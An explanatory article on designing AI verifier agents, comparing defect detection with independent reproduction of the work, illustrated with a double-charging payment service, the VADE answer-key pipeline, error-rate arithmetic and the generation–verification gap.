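# Designing AI verifier agents to detect defects rather than redo the task

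## Producers, verifiers and defects

A verifier agent is an AI agent that checks another AI agent's work, such as a computer program, a mathematical proof or a financial analysis. It can search the finished work for defects, or it can redo the task without looking at the first result and then compare the two. Developers face this choice whenever they let agents work with little human review, and it affects the instructions a verifier needs and the mistakes it is likely to miss.

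### Agents, pipelines and context

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines an agent as a large language model that uses tools on its own in a loop. In *VReAct*, Afoud and Wu (2026) describe how the model receives a goal, calls tools such as a search engine or a command line, reads the results, and continues until it decides that it has finished. In the most common design, the same model chooses each action and judges whether the result is good enough, and nothing outside the loop can reject the output.

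A pipeline is a set of model calls or agents in which one works on another's output. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, where code fixes the order of the steps, from agents, which direct their own steps. A pipeline of agents can mix the two if code starts a second agent when the first finishes and each agent decides how to do its own part. In one simple pattern from the guide, one model call writes a response, another evaluates it and returns feedback, and the two steps repeat in a loop.

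A model's context is the text it receives as input when it generates its next output. This includes the developer's instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far, and any documents or tool results received along the way. The model's only other source of information is its training. After an hour of work, an agent's context is full of its own reasoning, including its early guesses about what the task meant. A fresh context is a new session that contains none of that reasoning. Two agents running on the same model can therefore have very different information.

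Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, tested a pipeline that combines these elements. A coding agent works until it considers its task complete. A separate model, the critic, then starts in a fresh context with the task and the coding agent's changes. The critic can run its own checks in the same workspace but is not permitted to edit the work. It sends its findings to the coding agent, which then revises the work.

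The coding agent in this pipeline is the *producer*, the agent that does the task and hands over the finished work. The critic is the *verifier*, a term for any agent that checks the producer's work, by whatever method. Researchers also use names such as builder, generator and executor for the producer, and critic, judge and reviewer for the verifier. Producer and verifier are roles, so the same model can fill both in separate sessions.

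### A payment service that charges twice

Suppose a customer pays for something on a phone and the connection drops before the reply arrives. *The Idempotency HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2020) points out that the phone cannot determine whether the request or the reply was lost. The payment may never go through if the app doesn't retry, but the customer may pay twice if it does.

Payment companies therefore design their systems so that a retry is safe. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes the usual method. The app attaches a label, called an idempotency key, to the payment request. The server stores the result of the first request that carries this key, and returns the same result to any later request with the same key. ("Idempotent" means that doing something twice has the same effect as doing it once.)

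Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, use this rule as an example of what a verifier might check in a program that an AI agent has written. Their example includes a program that breaks the rule:

| | In the payment service |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Retrying a payment never creates a second transaction |
| Input that exposes the defect | Send a payment request, let it time out, send it again |
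| Required result | One transaction on record |
| Observed result | Two transactions on record |

The *specification* is the statement of what the work must achieve, and the requirement in the first row is one line of it. A *defect* is a specific way the work fails its specification or contradicts its evidence. The part about evidence matters mostly outside software. For example, if an analyst's report gives a company's revenue as $41 million but the filing it cites lists $14 million, the report has a defect even if nobody wrote a requirement about that number.

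Whether something counts as a defect depends on what the specification covers. Sion and April deliberately left some points open in the specification for the payment service in their experiments, including whether an empty idempotency key is valid. A program that accepts empty keys and one that rejects them both satisfy the specification. A verifier can usefully ask whoever wrote the specification about empty keys, but it has not found a defect in the program.

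The double charge is also easy to overlook because the first transaction is correct. *The Art of Software Testing* (Myers, 2012) gives the similar example of a payroll program that prints the right paychecks but is still wrong if it also prints paychecks for employees who do not exist. A verifier that only confirms that payments go through will pass the faulty service, so it must also look for payments that should not be there.

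The timeout and retry in the table form a *witness*, evidence that lets a third party confirm a reported defect. Anyone with access to the service can send the two requests and count the transactions. The witness includes the required result as well as the input. Myers insists that every test case state the correct output in advance, because people otherwise tend to accept a wrong result that looks plausible.

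### Detecting, reproducing, scoring and repairing

People use "verification" for several jobs. Afoud and Wu's list of its meanings includes self-critique, confidence estimation, reranking, formal proof, and the use of models to grade reasoning steps during training. Four jobs are especially easy to confuse, and the payment service helps to separate them.

To detect a defect, the verifier looks for a case in which the finished program violates the specification. It might read the code and notice that the program records a transaction before looking up the idempotency key, or it might simulate a timeout and count the transactions afterwards. Either way, it identifies a specific requirement that the program violates and, ideally, a witness (a concrete case that demonstrates the violation).

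**Reproducing the work.** The verifier receives the specification but not the program, and writes a second payment service of its own. Someone then sends the same requests to both services and compares the results. If one records two transactions and the other records one, at least one of them is wrong, and it takes another look at the specification to settle which. If the second agent also forgot about retries, both services record two transactions and the comparison turns up nothing, which is one reason the two methods differ in what they can catch. (Programmers also talk about "reproducing a bug," but they mean making a known failure happen again, which is a different activity.)

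A verifier can read a program and return a score, say 4 out of 10. Scores are useful for choosing the best of several candidates. Zhang and colleagues note research in which trained verifiers score complete solutions or individual steps for this purpose. They separately mention critics trained to highlight bugs.

A verifier that gives a low score without locating a defect has not detected one. The 4 might reflect the double charge, missing documentation or an unusual coding style. Nobody can confirm or refute it, since there is no request to send and no line of code to inspect. The producer cannot do much with it either, and may rewrite a part that worked. A score can also be misleadingly high. A service that handles every ordinary payment correctly but charges twice after a timeout could easily earn a 9.

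A bare "reject" has the same weakness. Sion and April argue that a person deciding on a release needs to see the evidence behind a verdict. They leave an overall trust score out of their proposed report because there is no empirical basis for combining different kinds of evidence into one number. A low score may still be a good reason to look harder. It becomes a detection once the verifier can name the requirement and say how the program fails it.

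**Repairing the work.** To repair the work, an agent changes the program so that it looks up the key before recording anything. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) divides a verification loop into four stages: execute the task, observe the result, compare it with the original intent, and correct any discrepancy. Detection covers the second and third stages, and repair is the fourth. The paper emphasizes observation most, and says it should use a different route from the one that produced the result, because many defects can't be detected by the process that caused them. For example, the payment service may reply to the retry with an ordinary success message, so the duplicate can be found only by checking the database.

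Sion and April do not let their verifier repair anything, arguing that a verifier that fixes the program becomes a second builder with a builder's incentives. The verifier returns the sequence of requests, the observed behavior and the guarantee the program violated, and the producer makes the change. Myers recommends a similar division for human programmers, in which someone else does the testing but the original programmer fixes the errors, since that person can usually do so most efficiently. A repair is new work and needs its own check, whoever makes it.

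### The four outcomes of a check

When a verifier checks the payment service for double charges, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Verifier reports a double charge | Verifier reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The service charges twice after a timeout | Defect found | Defect missed |
| The service charges once | Sound work flagged (a false alarm) | Sound work passed |

The two outcomes in the right-hand column look identical to anyone waiting for the result, because in both cases the verifier has found nothing. It helps if the verifier also lists what it did not check. In the example from Sion and April, the list includes retries that reach several copies of the server at once, so a reader knows that the lack of reported defects does not cover that case.

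To measure how often a verifier misses defects, researchers need work with known defects. They can create it by adding defects on purpose, called *seeded defects*, as Sion and April did with their payment service. One seeded defect tied the idempotency key to the customer's login session instead of to the customer, so a retry from a new session would no longer match the first request. The other also tied the markers that let a user page through a list to the session. In ten runs, five with each defect, the producer's own tests never caught the defect, while a verifier using the same model in a fresh context caught it six times.

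The same verifier also raised false alarms in two runs. Its tests required the service to accept passwords made of characters that the computer cannot encode. The specification neither required nor prohibited this, so a correct program failed the check.

Three rates describe how well a verifier performs over many checks. The *detection rate*, which machine learning researchers call recall, is the share of defective pieces of work, or of known defects, that the verifier finds. For the two seeded defects above, it was 60% for the verifier and zero for the producer's tests. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound work that the verifier flags. *Precision* is the share of the verifier's reports that are true defects.

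These rates are easy to mix up because each is a share of something different. Suppose 200 of 1,000 payment services charge twice. A verifier correctly reports 150 of the 200 and wrongly reports 80 of the 800 sound ones, so its detection rate is 75% and its false-alarm rate is 10%. Of its 230 reports, 150 are correct, so its precision is about 65%.

If the same verifier checks 1,000 services from a much better producer, and only 20 of them double-charge, then at the same rates it finds 15 of those and flags 98 sound services. Its precision drops to about 13%. The verifier is as good as before, but there are fewer defects to find, and the false alarms outnumber them. A single rate is not very informative without the others, because a verifier can get a perfect detection rate by flagging everything or avoid false alarms by flagging nothing.

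A verifier's measured performance also depends on whether one counts pieces of work or defects. Suppose a verifier rejects the double-charging service, but only because of the mistaken rule about passwords. This is a success if one counts pieces of work, since the verifier flagged a defective service, but it is both a miss and a false alarm if one counts defects. The customer still pays twice after the producer makes the unnecessary password change.

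### Where the separation comes from

The idea of having one party do the work and another check it is much older than AI agents. Myers advises programmers to avoid testing their own programs, partly because a programmer who has misunderstood the specification will probably carry the same misunderstanding into the tests. For critical software, whose failure could affect safety or cause large losses, engineers turned this advice into a formal practice called independent verification and validation. Verification checks whether the software matches its specification, and validation checks whether it meets the needs it was built for. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers set out requirements for planning such checks in the first edition of its standard 1012, IEEE (1986). According to its foreword, any project with an independent checking group should specify how the group will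 stay independent. A later edition, IEEE (2005), explains the benefit as a "fresh viewpoint" that catches subtle errors overlooked by people too close to the solution, and it extends independence from staff to management and funding. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software* describes how the US Navy had one naval laboratory write the software for its Trident submarines and a separate one check it. It also reports a drawback noticed by the Air Force, that findings take longer to reach the developers when the checking team is further removed from their daily work.

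## Looking for defects compared with redoing the work

Detecting defects and reproducing the work require different inputs, and the two methods tend to miss different defects.

### What each check sees, does and returns

A *detector*, a verifier that looks for defects, receives the specification, the finished work and usually the evidence behind it. It returns a list of defects, which may be empty. Each entry identifies a sentence, a line of code or an input and gives the reason it is wrong. A detector does not have to know the right answer. It can reject the payment service that charges twice by finding one retry that creates a second transaction, without working out how the service should be written.

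A *reproducer* is a verifier that does the task again. It receives the specification and the evidence but not the finished work. To reach a verdict, another agent, the *comparer*, has to find out whether the reproducer's result differs from the finished work and why.

| | Detector | Reproducer |
|---|---|---|
| Sees | Specification, evidence and finished work | Specification and evidence |
| Does | Tests the claims or behavior of the work | Does the task again |
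| Returns | Located defects, or none | A second result |
| Still to be done | Confirm each reported defect | Compare the results and trace each difference to its cause |

Models asked to check a solution sometimes redo the work instead. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models judge solutions to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The models tended to write their own solution and compare it with the one they were given. When their own solution was wrong, they rejected correct work. On hard problems, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections contained a mistake in the verifier's own solution. The models are old and mostly small, so the percentage may not hold for current ones.

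*Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) similarly warns that a verifier that merely produces another fluent solution can overturn a correct answer. It proposes auditing the answer for a concrete inconsistency, such as an arithmetic error or a violated constraint, and keeping the answer if there is none. A detector that quietly re-solves the problem gets little of the benefit of reproduction, because it has already read the producer's answer and no comparer investigates which solution is wrong.

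### What a result proves

One counterexample refutes a general claim. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but for n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. The procedure for checking derivations in *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark of theoretical physics problems, likewise treats a numerical case as able to refute a general claim but not to prove one.

A detector that finds nothing therefore proves little, though it may provide some evidence that the work is sound. The strength of that evidence depends on the detection rate. In the earlier example, 200 of the 1,000 payment services charge twice. A verifier that finds 75% of the faulty services and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones passes 770 services, 50 of them faulty. A clean report then lowers the chance that a service is faulty from 20% to about 6%. With the same false-alarm rate, a verifier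 that found only 30% of the faulty services would pass 860, 140 of them faulty, and a clean report would lower the chance only to about 16%.

Agreement between two results doesn't prove that they're correct either. It makes a random slip unlikely, since two agents rarely misread the same digit in the same way, but it doesn't rule out a mistake that both agents would make. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how common this is when AI models answer questions about medical images. They had each model retry questions it had answered wrongly, without seeing its earlier answer. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer was the same as the original error or compatible with it, so hiding the first answer is not enough to prevent the same mistake. The figure may be lower elsewhere, because the study used six small open models and reading a scan leaves little room for a different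 route to the answer.

Disagreement between the original result and the verifier's shows that at least one is wrong only if the task has exactly one right answer. If the task has several, both may be right.

### Reproduction in the VADE pipeline

*VADE* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of reproduction by AI agents. VADE is a pipeline that writes difficult questions about finance, law, energy and medicine for testing and training other models. Each question needs an answer key, which the paper calls a reference analysis. Nobody can run tests on a financial analysis as they can on a program, and expert reviewers are expensive, so the pipeline checks the answer key by reproduction.

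An agent first collects *evidence fragments*, verbatim quotations from public documents such as company filings. It uses these to work out the reference analysis and a list of required outputs, the specific values and classifications that a correct answer must contain. Ordinary code then checks that every quotation appears in its source and recalculates every arithmetic step. This simple form of defect detection found that about 6% of the agents' outputs in finance and 9% in law contained a quotation that was not in the sources word for word.

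The reproducer receives the evidence fragments, the objective of the analysis, and a neutral description of each required output, including its unit but not its value. It must derive every output and name the fragments it used. If the evidence does not determine an output, the reproducer must report a gap instead of guessing. It also may not conclude that an institution, such as a bank, belongs to a category because it is missing from a document's list of institutions that do not.

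The comparer goes through the outputs one at a time and labels each an exact match, a match within the permitted tolerance, a difference, or not reproduced. It may not widen a tolerance to make two numbers agree. What happens next depends on the cause of the difference:

- If the reference analysis or its evidence is defective, the work goes back to the earliest step that the defect affects.
- If the reproducer made a mistake, a fresh reproduction starts.
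- If a tool or a model call failed, only the failed part runs again.
- If the comparer cannot determine the cause, a separate adjudicator decides.

In one example, about the storage company Public Storage, the reproducer was at fault. The task was to explain why the company's profit margin had fallen further in one quarter than over the half-year. The first reproduction correctly calculated the margins and the difference between them, but left out how much each type of cost contributed to that difference. The comparer recorded the omission as a difference that mattered, and the next reproduction produced all nine required outputs.

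Even when everything matches, the comparer reopens the evidence and checks the premises that the two analyses may share, such as the company, the period, the document version and how far the conclusion goes. Some defects still get through. When Chen and colleagues later rechecked 50 finished finance tasks, which had all passed reproduction and two further reviews, they found defects in 4 of the answer keys.

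During production, the comparison exposed a defect in 5.9% of the finance candidates and 16.2% of the law candidates.

### A bank's loan-loss allowance

One VADE task concerns SouthState, an American bank. A bank's allowance for credit losses is its estimate of how much of the money it has lent will not be repaid. SouthState's allowance rose 33% between December 2024 and June 2025. The question is whether the increase shows that its loans had become riskier.

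| | December 2024 | June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total loans | $33.9 billion | $47.3 billion | +39% |
| Allowance as a share of loans (coverage) | 1.37% | 1.31% | −0.06 percentage points |
| Loans from acquisitions, as a share of all loans | 13% | 34% | +20 percentage points |

The allowance grew more slowly than the loans, so coverage fell. The reference analysis calls the 33% increase "non-diagnostic" because the increase alone does not show that the portfolio contains higher losses. The lower coverage does not show that the loans got safer either, because the bank had acquired many loans and the mix had changed.

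A producer might hand over this draft: "SouthState's allowance for credit losses rose 33% in six months. The quality of its loans therefore worsened."

A detector would first check the 33%, which is correct. A good detector would then test the "therefore" by asking what else could make an allowance grow, such as the bank having more loans. It looks up the two loan totals, divides the allowances by them, and finds that coverage fell. It reports the second sentence as a defect, with the loan totals and the two coverage ratios as evidence. Anyone with the filing and a calculator can confirm the report, and the detector did not have to decide whether the loans got worse.

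It could also easily miss the defect. The only number in the draft is right, and the source supports it. The defect is an omission, and a detector that works through the draft line by line may never come across the loan totals. The draft also suggests an explanation (more money set aside, so worse loans) that sounds reasonable to anyone who has just read it.

A reproducer never reads the draft. It receives the question and the evidence, and perhaps a list of outputs such as total loans, coverage at each date, and a classification of the increase. It calculates that coverage fell and classifies the increase as non-diagnostic. The comparer finds that this conclusion conflicts with the draft's, reopens the filing, and sees that the draft did not account for the growth in lending. The draft goes back to the producer with that explanation.

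This works only if the reproducer has the right material. Suppose the producer also assembled the evidence, and included the allowance at both dates but not the loan totals. A careful reproducer would report that the evidence does not settle the question, but a careless one would repeat the producer's mistake, and the comparer would record a match. The list of outputs matters as well. Mentioning coverage there would give the reproducer a strong hint, but a producer that never thought about coverage would not have included it.

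Chen and colleagues also gave the real question to six models. All six concluded that the increase was non-diagnostic, but none passed, because each added an error of its own. Three attributed the change in the allowance to the acquisitions, which the sources do not establish. If two of those three had been the producer and the reproducer, they would have agreed on the unsupported claim. If only the producer had made it, a comparison limited to the listed outputs could still have missed it, since nobody had asked for a cause. A detector that requires evidence for every sentence is more likely to catch such a claim.

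### Replacing the reproducer with an inspector

Chen and colleagues tested whether a detector could do the reproducer's job. They took 133 defects from the production records, 56 in finance and 77 in law, that reproduction had exposed and the pipeline had then repaired. They gave an inspector the reference analyses as they stood before the repair, along with the evidence, and told it to find what was wrong. A second inspector then read the first one's report and inspected the analysis again. Both inspectors ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had built most of the analyses, and had the same budget as the reproducer.

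Other language models judged the inspectors' reports against the repair made in production. A defect counted as found if either inspector identified it, and as partly found if an inspector raised a concern about the right item but described the wrong problem.

| | Defects | Found | Partly found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 56 | 35 | 3 | 18 |
| Law | 77 | 41 | 12 | 24 |
| Total | 133 | 76 (57%) | 15 (11%) | 42 (32%) |

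The misses were not trivial. For 29 of the 42, the production repair had changed the core conclusion of the analysis.

The inspectors found most cases of missing evidence, numerical errors and errors of scope. These defects leave visible signs, such as a total that does not match or a figure from the wrong period. The inspectors did worse when an analysis was internally consistent but the same evidence also supported another reasonable answer, missing 16 of 28 such defects. They also missed 7 of 12 conclusions that went beyond the evidence.

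The paper's explanation is that an inspector checks whether each step holds, so it will pass any analysis in which every step does. For example, a filing might give a company's profit under standard accounting rules and also an adjusted figure, while the question asks only about "profit." An analysis that uses the adjusted figure throughout contains no wrong step. A reproducer that starts from the filing may well use the standard figure, and comparing the two results would then show that the question has two answers.

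Zhou and colleagues observed a similar pattern in ordinary problem solutions. Weak models made visible errors, such as contradicting themselves, while strong models made an early mistake and then reasoned coherently from it. One verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from a weak model but only 17% of those from a much stronger one. Internal consistency may therefore become a less useful sign of correctness as the models producing the solutions improve.

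The experiment included only defects that reproduction had already caught, so reproduction scores 100% by construction, and the 57% is not a general detection rate for inspectors. Suppose the same analyses contained another 67 defects that reproduction had missed, and an inspector would have found 60 of them. The inspector would then have found 136 of the 200 defects, and reproduction 133. The experiment does not rule this out. It also included no sound analyses, so it provides no false-alarm rate for the inspectors.

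The inspectors' worst category also matters more for exam questions than it would for much everyday analysis. VADE produces answer keys, and an answer key is defective if it rejects a second reasonable answer. In an ordinary report, choosing one of two defensible measures may be acceptable if the writer states the choice.

### A test that did not start from reproduction's successes

Another experiment in the same paper avoids this selection. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the source documents behind 50 finished finance tasks and had it write a new task from each set in one session, including the question, answer and scoring points, with no checks along the way. Each new task then went through two checks. In one, a reviewer compared the answer with the sources. In the other, a reproducer derived an answer from the sources without seeing the original, and a comparer then examined the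 differences.

Together the checks found defects in 16 of the 50 answers. The review, which read the work against its sources, found 12 of them, and only reproduction and comparison exposed the other 4. The results do not include how many of those 12 answers reproduction would have caught by itself, so they do not show which method catches more. The counts also leave out any defects that both checks missed.

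The kinds of defect help explain why the review did better here than the inspectors had. In 10 of the 16 tasks, the answer itself was wrong: it left out something important, used the wrong period or accounting basis, contained a numerical error, or misdescribed a source. In 7, the answer did not fit the question because it omitted something the question required or relied on documents from after the question's cutoff date. One task had both problems. A reader who can see both the question and the answer can spot a mismatch between them without solving anything. The reviewer also did more than read for plausibility. Chen and colleagues modeled this check on the VADE review, which recalculates every important number and conclusion, and so uses part of the reproducer's method while keeping the answer in view.

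Medical researchers face the same choice when they extract data from published trials to combine the results. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* describes a study by Buscemi and colleagues that used 30 randomized trials to compare two people extracting the data independently with one person extracting it and another checking. Independent extraction led to fewer errors (a difference of 21.7% in the total error rate) but took 49 minutes longer on average. The combined medical results hardly changed, which shows that a lower error rate doesn't necessarily change the conclusion people care about. Data extraction is also close to ideal for redoing the work, since most entries have one right value and two forms are easy to compare.

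### Work with more than one right result

A reproduced result is much harder to interpret when correct results can differ. Two correct payment services may share almost no code and may behave differently in cases the specification leaves open, such as an empty idempotency key.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, measured how often a difference between programs is a defect. They studied bug fixes that AI tools had written for real Python projects and that had passed the benchmark's tests. For each one, a language model tried to write a test on which the AI fix behaved differently from the human developers' fix. It succeeded for 29.6% of the AI fixes. The researchers examined 77 of these by hand and judged only 28.6% of them certainly incorrect. A verifier that rejected every fix that behaved differently from the human one would have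 raised many false alarms.

Some of the differences pointed to real defects. In one case, a mathematics library gave an error when creating an ordinary point, saying that its coordinates were imaginary. The developers corrected the check for imaginary numbers, while the AI tool turned the check off under the conditions described in the bug report. Both fixes removed the error, but when a test created a point with a truly imaginary coordinate, the developers' version rejected it and the AI tool's version accepted it. Comparing the versions showed where to look, but deciding that one was wrong required knowing what the library should do.

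For programs, it makes sense to compare only what the specification determines. *Veritas* (2026), a system that generates verifiers for agent tasks, tells the verifiers to test final results and other observable behavior, and to ignore private implementation details and wording that the task does not prescribe. Each test should use the weakest comparison that separates correct from incorrect solutions.

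Data analysis causes more trouble, because the result depends on the choice of method. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 agents test the same six hypotheses on ten years of trading data for one investment fund. On whether trading volume had grown, the middle half of the estimates covered a range of 10.7 percentage points per year. Whether agents measured volume in dollars or in shares accounted for 95% of the variation. If the share price doubles while the number of shares traded stays the same, dollar volume doubles. Among agents that used the same measure, the range was at most 0.25 points.

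A comparer that traced the difference here to its cause would report that the specification never defined "volume." That is more useful to the person who asked the question than the serious conflict it would report if it looked only at the numbers.

Defining the quantity in advance helps, but analyses can still disagree. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) fixed the quantity that every agent had to estimate and had another AI agent screen the analyses for invalid methods. Of 4,946 analyses, 3,303 passed. On a question about television news and political views, the analyses that passed still disagreed about the direction of the effect. The researchers had deliberately varied the prompts, and some encouraged agents to look for a positive finding, so the results probably varied more than they would have under neutral instructions. Even so, a single reproduction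 would have been weak evidence for or against any of these analyses.

A second version of an essay or strategy memo often has no parts that correspond to the original's. Two good essays on the same question may use different arguments and examples, so a list of their differences would be long and mostly irrelevant. A verifier can still reproduce particular parts, such as a calculation or a date. For the rest, it is more practical to take the claims one at a time and look for evidence against each.

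### Evidence that both agents share

Hiding the producer's conclusion from the reproducer does not help if the producer's choice of evidence already determines the conclusion. Chen and colleagues found this in a banking task about a community program. An agent had written the question and then selected evidence for it. The reproducer worked from that evidence and reached the reference answer, and the task passed. But the question also allowed other public documents, and one of them explicitly supported an answer based on the amount for California. That answer would have counted as wrong under the answer key.

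The reproducer could not discover this because the California figure was not in the documents it had received. The defect was again a second reasonable answer, which reproduction was good at exposing in the inspector experiment, but here the support for that answer was outside the selected evidence.

More reproductions from the same evidence would not have helped, because a verifier has to search beyond it. In the VADE pipeline, another agent does this later. It receives only the finished question and searches public sources for a definition or document version that would lead to a different answer. This review sent back 21.2% of the finance tasks that the pipeline eventually delivered, for such ambiguities or other problems with the question. A detector that sees only the sources the producer cited can be just as limited as a reproducer, so both kinds of verifier benefit from being able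 to search for themselves.

### Finding the cause of a difference

*PHYRD* has an agent solve each physics problem without seeing the reference solution. A joint review then considers the agent's attempt alongside the problem, the reference solution and the records of earlier checks. If the attempt and the reference disagree, the one that seems less trustworthy is not necessarily at fault. The solver may have made an error, the wording may be ambiguous, or the reference may be defective. If the review leads to a change in the wording, another agent has to solve the new version blind.

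In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark in which AI agents restore old software or write engineering programs from a specification, and hidden checking programs grade the results. While building and auditing the benchmark, they found 28 defects in their own checking, 24 of which had caused it to reject correct work. They had at first blamed the AI model in 27 of the 28 cases.

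Agreement among several AI-written programs helped to correct errors in the reference. In one task, three models produced identical foreign-currency figures that differed from the reference, which included a scaling factor missing from the specification. In another, three models produced identical logs that ran one step ahead of the reference, and again the reference was wrong.

A reference answer can be right even when several independent results agree against it. In one task about areas, four AI-written programs agreed on a number that differed from the reference because they used a different convention for area, but the reference was right. The shape was a polygon whose edges cross, like a bow tie. The program that created the reference had repaired the shape before measuring its area, while the grading process measured it without the repair. Without the repair, the usual area formula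 counts one half of a bow tie as positive and the other as negative, so the two halves can cancel out.

A majority vote would have replaced a correct value with an incorrect one, so Liu and colleagues recommend checking that both sides compute the same quantity before declaring a reference wrong.

A disagreement can instead be used to design a test, as Jin and colleagues did with their medical images. When a blind second answer contradicted an answer that the verifier had accepted, they reduced the conflict to the smallest visible difference between the two, such as which side of the body a finding was on. The model then examined the image for that difference alone, in a fresh context and with both answers hidden. They used a fixed rule to decide whether the observation supported the original answer. The procedure caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the verifier had accepted, but it also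 withdrew acceptance from 12.1% of the correct ones. It was still more selective than treating the second answer as a vote, and it produced a specific observation that someone could check.

### Matching the check to the work

The table shows which check the evidence supports for exposing each kind of defect. It does not cover how much effort each check takes compared with doing the task, which is a separate question. Where both checks are recommended, reproduction can show where to look, and detection can then establish what is wrong.

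| Work or suspected defect | Suitable check | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Program that may fail on particular inputs | Detection | One failing input settles the matter, while a second program may differ for legitimate reasons |
| General claim in mathematics or physics | Detection, to refute it | A counterexample is decisive, but successful cases do not prove the claim |
| Data copied from documents | Reproduction | Most entries have one right value and are easy to compare |
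| Numerical error, wrong period or missing evidence | Detection first | The VADE inspectors found most of these |
| Answer that does not fit the question | Detection | The verifier needs to see both the question and the answer |
| Consistent analysis where the same evidence allows another answer | Reproduction | The inspectors missed 16 of 28 |
| Conclusion that goes beyond the evidence | Both | The inspectors missed 7 of 12, but a reproducer may add the same unsupported claim |
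| Statistical analysis with several defensible methods | Several reproductions | The spread shows how much depends on the method, once a comparer has traced it to particular choices |
| Essay or strategy memo | Detection, claim by claim | There is no single result to compare, though a verifier can reproduce individual calculations |
| Important source missing from the selected evidence | Either, with freedom to search | Neither check can use a document that it never receives |

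## Is finding a defect easier than doing the task?

The case for a specialized detector depends on three claims: checking a result takes less work than producing it, an agent can find defects in work it could not have produced, and it can find them without redoing the work. Each claim is true for only some tasks.

### The work of producing and the work of checking

Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 by hand takes a lot of trial division, but a single multiplication confirms that 83 × 97 is right. You can check a completed Sudoku grid by reading each row, column and box once and looking for repeated numbers, but filling it in may require trying many combinations, and nobody knows a method that avoids this for every puzzle as the grids get larger.

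Some results are easy to check only if the producer supplies extra information. Suppose a bakery can make at most 10 cakes a day, at most 6 of them chocolate. It earns $3 on each chocolate cake and $2 on each plain one. A program recommends making 6 chocolate and 4 plain cakes, which earns $26. The plan clearly respects both limits, but it isn't obvious that no other plan earns more.

The program can prove this by also giving two multipliers, 2 for the first limit and 1 for the second:

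2 × (chocolate + plain) + 1 × chocolate ≤ 2 × 10 + 1 × 6 = 26

The left side adds up to $3 for each chocolate cake and $2 for each plain one, which is what the bakery earns, so no plan can earn more than $26. Zhou and colleagues mention such certificates and factoring as cases where checking is easier than solving. The person checking does not need to trust the program or know how it found the plan. A developer who requires a quotation for every figure in a report uses the same idea, since the producer does a little more work and the verifier does much less.

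Finding a defect stops being easier than doing the task when a false claim is quick to write and slow to refute. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that it takes at least five fifth powers to add up to another fifth power. The one-line claim stood until 1966, when Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin used a computer search to find that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. An agent can likewise write "the program handles every valid input" in seconds, and a verifier may need a long search to find an input that fails.

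"Checking" can mean finding a defect or confirming one that someone has already located. Confirming is usually quick, and anyone with a calculator can confirm the 1966 result in a minute. Finding a defect may take longer than the original work did.

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to compare AI models without an answer key. Eight models write mathematics questions for one another, answer them, and criticize the answers. An answer stands unless a critic gives valid evidence against it, such as a counterexample or an algebraic error in a particular step. A panel of other models rules on each criticism, and people decide when the panel disagrees. A person who could not certify a 50-page proof can often still tell whether one step follows from the previous one. The ranking of the models stayed consistent when weaker models replaced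 the human adjudicators. This suggests that judging whether a reported error is real takes less ability than finding it, although a stable ranking can hide some wrong rulings.

Some defects have no witness that can be checked so locally. If an analyst falsely claims that a cheaper supplier exists, the verifier would have to check every supplier to refute the claim. Omissions can be similarly hard to detect. A literature review may contain only true sentences but leave out the one trial that contradicts its conclusion. To notice the gap, the verifier has to search the literature, which was most of the producer's work. An omission in a program is easier to detect because the verifier can run the program on the input that was overlooked.

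Marro and colleagues propose a partial remedy. A critic in their system may object that an answer cannot be checked with reasonable effort, for example because it asserts a major step without justification. If the adjudicators agree, the answer fails just as it would for an error. This gives the producer a reason to supply the justification, which it can often do with less effort than anyone else. The remedy does not help with the missing trial, since the review looks complete without it.

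### Measuring the generation–verification gap

Even if checking takes less work in principle, a language model may not be better at checking than at doing the task. Researchers call the difference between these two abilities the *generation–verification gap*, and they have defined it in several ways.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define it by how much a verifier improves a collection of answers. The producer answers each question many times (128 in their experiments), the verifier scores the answers, and the researchers discard those with low scores:

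gap = accuracy of the answers kept − accuracy of all the answers

They also use a relative gap, which divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible, so going from 90% to 95% counts as much as going from 0% to 50%.

A verifier can produce a positive gap even if it misses many errors. Suppose 40 of 100 answers are correct, and the verifier discards half of the wrong ones and 30% of the correct ones. It keeps 28 correct answers and 30 wrong ones, so accuracy rises from 40% to about 48%, a gap of about 8 points, even though half of the errors remain. By this definition, the gap is positive whenever the verifier's detection rate is higher than its false-alarm rate, however poor both are.

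*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses a related definition, in which the gap is positive if a verifier picks the correct answer from several candidates more often than a single attempt is correct. Majority voting counts as a verifier under this definition, and it produced a positive gap on three of the paper's test sets without checking any answer for defects.

Song and colleagues found that models can fail at a check that is easy in theory. They gave models 288 four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. The largest Qwen-2 model solved 9% of them per attempt, but filtering its answers with its own checks raised accuracy to about 26%. A model a tenth of the size solved 2% and gained nothing from checking. The researchers suggest that training data contains plenty of checked mathematics but few checked Sudokus, so the smaller models lack the reasoning the check requires.

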